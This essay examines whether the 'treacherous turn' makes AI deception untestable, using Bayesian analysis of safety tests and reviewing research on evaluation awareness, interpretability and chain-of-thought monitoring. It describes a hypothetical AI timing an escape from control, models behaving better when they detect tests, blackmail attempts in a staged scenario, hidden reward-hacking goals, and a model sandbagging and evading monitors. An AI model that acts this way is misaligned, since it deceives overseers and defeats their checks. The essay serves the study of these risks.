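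Some deceptive systems would also have a reason to act too early. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of escaping human control now. It would have a 90% chance later if it kept the same goal, but there is only a 2% chance that its goal will survive retraining until then. Waiting gives it a 1.8% chance of success, so it should act now, even though it has a 95% chance of failing where people can see it. An AI that expected to keep its goal would wait. The theory therefore predicts failed attempts in some circumstances. If frequently retrained systems had the opportunity for a long time but never tried, that would count against it.

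Developers can also copy an AI, put each copy in a different situation, examine its workings and retrain it, which nobody can do to a god or a spy. If a system's behaviour revealed a hidden goal in one situation out of a thousand, 5,000 independent trials would have a 99.3% chance of exposing it at least once. This advantage largely disappears if the copies can all tell when they are being tested, because they would all behave well for the same reason.

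Danaher thinks we have more reason to be suspicious of an AI than of God, because a few observations of an AI in a box tell us less about it than the whole of creation would tell us about its creator. That is true of the AI's outward behaviour, but developers can also examine its internal workings. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently intelligent AI would expect this and "adjust its thinking accordingly". Here he comes closest to the sceptical theist, since an AI that could control everything we might observe would leave us with no evidence of its goals. But researchers can also measure how well an AI controls its own thinking.

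### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change our minds. For two hypotheses, it says that

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | deceptive)

Suppose a safe system passes a test 99% of the time and a deceptive one passes 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so someone who began with even odds should now think there is a 52% chance that it is safe. If deceptive systems passed only 10% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by 9.9 and raise the chance to 91%.

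| | Deceptive systems pass 90% of the time | Deceptive systems pass 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of safety before the test | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of safety after a pass | 52% | 91% |
| Chance of safety after a failure | 9% | 1% |

The treacherous turn is a reason to think the first column is more realistic. Even in that column, a failure is strong evidence of deception, because a deceptive system is ten times as likely to fail as a safe one. So the claim that a system has hidden goals is testable, but the test can provide only weak evidence against hidden goals, while it can provide strong evidence for them.

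By the same rule, if defenders of the risk argument would be more worried when an AI fails a test, they have to be at least slightly less worried when it passes. They can say that the reassurance is small, but they can't treat bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as irrelevant.

Repeating a test helps only if a deceptive system that passes once might fail later. Suppose a safe system has a 99% chance of passing each time and a deceptive one has a 90% chance, with each result independent. Ten passes in a row then multiply the odds that the system is safe by 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6. But if 90% of deceptive systems recognise the test and always pass, while the other 10% always fail, ten passes leave the odds almost unchanged. A developer would then learn more from a new kind of test than from repeating the old one.

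None of this shows that deception is likely. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu imagine a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The co-worker could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone, and the cookies would look the same either way. They say that the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence, and so is the theory that seemingly friendly AI systems secretly have malicious motives. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's methods are closer to theology than science.

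A weak test doesn't have to lead to paralysis if deception is rare, as in the comparison with cookies. If only one AI system in a thousand is deceptive to begin with, a system that passes a test most deceivers also pass has about a one in 1,100 chance of being deceptive. But we know that poisoners are rare because people have shared food at work countless times, usually without harm. We have no comparable experience with superintelligent systems, so our starting estimate of how likely they are to be deceptive has to come from what we know about how training shapes goals.

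The treacherous turn can therefore protect the goal premise from some reassuring evidence, but it can't support it. Someone who says an AI might be hiding a terrible goal still needs a separate reason to think it has one. Similarly, sceptical theism could at most defend belief in God against one objection.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also object to the claim that developers would get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. They expect a long middle period in which AI, much like Microsoft today, can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems then. This is a good objection to the idea that no earlier evidence could be relevant, though the period would be less useful if the systems improved at recognising tests as quickly as developers improved at designing them.

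Yampolskiy, who defends the risk argument, accepts in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that nobody can test superintelligent systems for safety yet because none exist. This is a more ordinary limitation than hidden goals, and it applies equally to anyone who claims that such systems would be safe. Researchers can already test whether today's models have the abilities that a treacherous turn would require.

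### Whether models recognise tests

One of these abilities is telling a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who showed transcripts of evaluations to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model could identify tests of alignment and could often identify their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models detect evaluations better, and that the improvement follows a regular curve.

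A model might recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from tests and from ordinary use. In all six, a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Given a random prompt of each kind, it would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

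These results don't show that the models were planning anything. Test prompts may be tidier or more dramatic than ordinary ones, and the classifier may partly be detecting that difference in style. A model could also know that it was in a test and behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether this knowledge affects a model's behavior, researchers have to remove it and see what changes.

### Looking inside a model

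Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They used a technique called the Jacobian lens, which translates some of a model's internal activity into words. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated how a small change in that state affects the state at the final layer, where the model selects its next word:

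*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the state at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in the text, *h*<sub>final,t′</sub> is the final state at the same position or a later one, and E is an average over positions and over a thousand texts. Multiplying a state by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and converting the result into a score for each word gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging picks out the words that a state makes more likely in general, not just in one text.

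They applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of Anthropic's staged blackmail scenarios. As the model read emails about an executive's affair, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the model's internal patterns for words related to testing, and ran it 30 times on each of six versions of the scenario. The model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%), up from 0 of 180.

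So recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour, and anyone who had seen only the 180 clean runs would have been too confident. This is the clearest evidence here for the worry behind the treacherous turn. But the model still refused in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds, and suppressing the patterns may have disturbed its reasoning in other ways. People also behave better when watched, so a model that behaves better when it notices a test isn't necessarily following a long-term plan.

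The lens also revealed goals that researchers had planted. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. The lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as this model began answering ordinary coding requests. Those words hardly ever appeared for a normal model. Another model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked this model an unrelated question, such as what 17 times 23 is. An older version of the technique showed neither word.

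These successes show that hidden goals can sometimes be detected, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew what they had planted, so they knew which words to count. The lens showed nothing unusual in the model that cheated when requests were unrelated to programming, so an auditor who tried only such requests would have missed the problem. Swoboda and colleagues warn of "interpretability illusions", in which a tool produces a plausible but misleading account of what a model is doing.

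Most of a model's activity also lies outside the part the lens can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that this part holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the total. Deliberate reasoning seems to depend on this part, and a complicated plot would probably require such reasoning, so the lens might detect one. But Gurnee and colleagues caution that a misaligned habit might become automatic enough to bypass the readable part.

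Anthropic's summary also describes an experiment relevant to Bostrom's claim that an AI could adjust its thinking. When the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, the concept appeared less strongly in its internal activity than when they told Claude to concentrate on it, but much more strongly than when they didn't mention it. Claude therefore had some control over this activity, though far too little to hide a thought reliably, and future models may have more.

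### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This is much easier than interpreting internal activity, and METR used chains of thought to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The text is useful only if it reflects the reasoning behind what the model does.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's fuller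 technical report, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

These findings therefore provide some evidence that an AI could fail tests on purpose, as Bostrom suggested. They are weak evidence about whether it would choose to, because they come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

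OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of them, while Astra received 40 flags. Astra would have misbehaved in 50 tasks if the monitor still caught 80% of cases, but in 100, the same as Sol, if it caught 40%.

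Other evidence supports OpenAI's claim. Astra was also less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in simulated workplaces, where testers can check what a model did without reading its reasoning. The improvement is probably real, though Bostrom's story also predicts better behaviour in tests. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on its chain of thought.

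How much evidence people will have about future systems depends partly on how companies design them. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.
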